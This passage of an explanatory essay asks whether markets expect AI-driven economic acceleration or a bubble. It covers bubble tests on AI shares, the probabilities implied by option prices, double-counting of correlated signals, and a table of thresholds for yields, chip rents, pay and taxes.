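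Chen and colleagues estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology during calmer years. They subtracted the part these explained and tested the rest for explosive growth. They found an explosive episode in the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000, though it was significant only at the 10% level and did not appear with every choice of calmer years. They found none in 2020–2025. But a boom can raise investment and patents, in which case the method subtracts part of the bubble too. The 2020–2025 result therefore limits how large a bubble could be but does not rule one out.

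In their simulations, PSY nearly always gives a positive result when investors price in a large new technology. It did not do so for the Nasdaq in 2020–2025, which is some evidence that investors had not priced in a technology that large. The strength of this evidence depends on whether AI resembles the simulated technology.

Older tests also assume that prices are about equally volatile at all times, so a turbulent period can look explosive. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) addresses this weakness. An earlier version of the Phillips test was positive for 11 of 12 large AI-related companies in 2022–2026, while the paper's own test was positive for six. Explosive episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended. Nvidia's had ended by September 2024, and the Nasdaq index had none.

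About one random price in ten would pass the threshold, so one of the six could easily be a false positive. Still, the contrast between individual companies and the index fits better with investors expecting a few winners than with them expecting the whole economy to speed up.

These data end before the autumn. In the week to 20 November 2026, the PHLX chip index fell by 17.1%, its worst week since September 2001, according to UDN. AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop* reported that five days later the index was still 24% below its 29 October close. It was back above 10,000 on 3 December but fell 6.4% the next day, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026).

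A crash does not prove there was a bubble, because in Pástor and Veronesi's model prices also fall when adoption of a new technology becomes likely. Valuations give mixed evidence. *AI Bubble*, from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, reports that on 1 October the S&P 500 stood at 41 times its average inflation-adjusted profits of the previous ten years, which is very high. But Nvidia traded at only about 18 times its expected profits later that month. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* recommends checking several kinds of evidence before calling anything a bubble, and concluded in May that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts, such as highly valued private developers and speculative data centers.

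### What option prices add

In the earlier example, a chipmaker's share price of 140 could mean a 10% chance of 500 or a 40% chance of 200. Option prices can distinguish the two cases. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, up to or on a certain date. A call with a strike price of 300 would be worth 20 in the first case, since it would have a 10% chance of paying 200, and nothing in the second.

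The prices of two call options on a share imply a probability of an extreme gain. Suppose a call with a strike price of 200 costs $4.00 and one at 210 costs $3.50. Buying the first and selling the second costs $0.50 and pays $10 if the share ends above 210, so the implied chance is about 5%. The Minneapolis Fed's *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* applies a more refined version of this method to shares, commodities and interest rates. The results are risk-neutral probabilities, which reflect investors' attitudes to risk as well as their forecasts.

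The Minneapolis Fed's main examples are moves of 20%, which are too small to reveal a belief in an economic transformation. *Tail SP 500 Call Options*, an online post from January 2025, examined much larger moves. The S&P 500 was then near 6,000. A call option on a fund priced at a tenth of the index cost about $6.60, and would pay off only if the index was above 9,000 at the end of 2027.

If the index ended at 12,000 or higher, that call would pay at least $300. Its price plus interest therefore implies at most about a 2.5% chance that the index would double. If an extra dollar mattered only half as much to investors in such a boom, the chance could be as high as 5%. The same reasoning implies at most about a 7% chance of a rise to 10,000.

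Options on Nvidia gave more weight to extreme gains. When the shares cost $147, a call with a strike price of $300 for January 2027 cost about $14. That price is consistent with at most an 11% chance that the shares would triple within two years. On 25 November 2026 the shares closed at $149.30, so they would have to double within two months for the call to pay anything.

More recent evidence covers much shorter periods. In 2025, Ahmed reported that traders in many individual shares worried more about missing gains than about losses, while the S&P 500 was unusually calm. In late May 2026, Moontower's *the singularity trade* still described "pockets of extreme bullishness" in option prices.

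Investors became more worried about losses in July 2026. *Hedging Demand Spikes Amid AI-Driven Market Rotation*, from Cboe, which runs the main US options exchange, measured how much more investors paid for one-month protection against a fall in the S&P 500 than for a bet on a similar rise. This gap rose from the 14th percentile to the 82nd within a week. In October, worry about AI shares again made options on technology shares more expensive, according to Traders Magazine's *VOL REPORT* (2026). Investors in the second half of 2026 were therefore paying more attention to losses than to extreme gains, at least when looking one month ahead.

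Long-dated share options are an imperfect gauge of expected growth because faster growth also raises discount rates, so the share index might not double even in a boom. Options on long-term interest rates would be a better gauge. If the price rose for options that pay out only when real yields pass 5% or 6%, the rise would be hard to explain by AI profits alone, though fear of government debt could also cause it.

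Options might also reveal the size of a bubble. A paper by Robert Jarrow and Simon Kwok uses put options, which give the right to sell, for this purpose (abstract reproduced in Capital Spectator, 2026). Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike price should cost the same as buying the share and owing the strike price. If the share costs $3 more than the option prices imply, the bubble in its price is at least $3. Such gaps can last when it is hard to bet against a share.

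### Counting the same evidence twice

When AI share prices rise, the shares that AI companies give their staff become more valuable, and California withholds more income tax as a result. These three increases count as one signal because the second and third follow from the first.

Counting one signal as several independent ones overstates the evidence. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that investors expect acceleration, which is odds of 1 to 4. A signal that is twice as likely if investors expect acceleration as if they don't doubles the odds. Three independent signals of this strength raise the odds to 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. If all three are the same signal, the odds double only once, to 2 to 4, and the probability is 33%.

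Most real cases are in between. If the second and third signals each add a quarter of the information that an independent signal would, each multiplies the odds by about 1.19 instead of 2. The probability is then 41%.

A second signal adds less if the first already made it likely. Once AI shares have soared, California's income tax withholding will probably rise whether investors expect faster growth, profits for a few companies or a quick resale, so the rise is almost no help in telling these apart. A rise in long-term real yields helps more, because AI shares can soar without it.

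Grouping the signals by cause leaves far fewer than their number suggests:

- AI share prices, which also drive share pay, much of California's withholding and the valuations of private AI companies.
- The scarcity of computing, which drives chip rents, memory prices and the price of old chips.
- Long-term real interest rates.
- Cash pay and long commitments to scarce workers.

Even these groups overlap, since spending by the hyperscalers raises both chip rents and chipmakers' profits.

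Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren, and Christensen and Rudebusch all found that yields fell around releases of leading closed models. But they studied many of the same releases and the same bond market, so their agreement mostly shows that the result holds across different methods, rather than providing three separate observations of investors' beliefs.

### Readings to fix in advance

After the fact, almost any move can seem to fit a favorite explanation. Fixing the thresholds beforehand prevents this.

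| Signal | Counts for expected acceleration | Counts against | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year real yield | Above 3.9% for three months | Below 2.8% | About 3.3% |
| Real yields around AI releases | Rise, most at long maturities | No rise | Fell in 2022–2025 |
| Signed five-year chip rents | Above 80% of one-year rents, for several models | 59% or less | One unsigned Chinese offer at 97% |
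| AI shares' price relative to dividends | More than twice that of other shares, with real yields also rising | Gap closes while AI keeps improving | Chip shares far below their June peak |
| Three-year options on the S&P 500 | At least a 10% weight on a doubling | Below 2.5% | Short-term options lean toward losses |
| Pay | Long, generous offers to scarce workers outside AI | Only AI specialists gain | Steep rises only for leading AI researchers |
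| Taxes | Corporate and sales taxes beat forecasts along with income tax | Gains only in income tax | California's boom is mainly in income tax |
| Output and productivity growth on the Stanford tracker | 95th percentile or higher | 20th percentile or lower | Neutral in July |

The two yield thresholds are the rates that Chow et al.'s model predicts without transformative AI and with a 20% chance of it by 2043. The model's predictions were above actual yields in 2022, so a yield above 3.9% would justify only a modest change of mind. For five-year chip rents, 59% matches the past trend in chip prices, and 80% would mean people expected rents to fall by only about 12% a year.

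The threshold for AI shares comes from *Hedging the Singularity*, in which demand for insurance against an unlikely leap can by itself produce a gap that large. The literature has no thresholds for options, pay and taxes, so the ones used here are judgments.

Combinations of signs are more informative than any single sign. If AI shares, long-term chip rents and distant real yields all rose together for several months, without a similar jump in expected government debt, expected acceleration would be the best explanation. If AI shares rose while real yields stayed flat, investors would more likely be expecting higher profits at a few companies. If real yields rose while AI shares fell, the first causes to check would be government debt and Federal Reserve policy.
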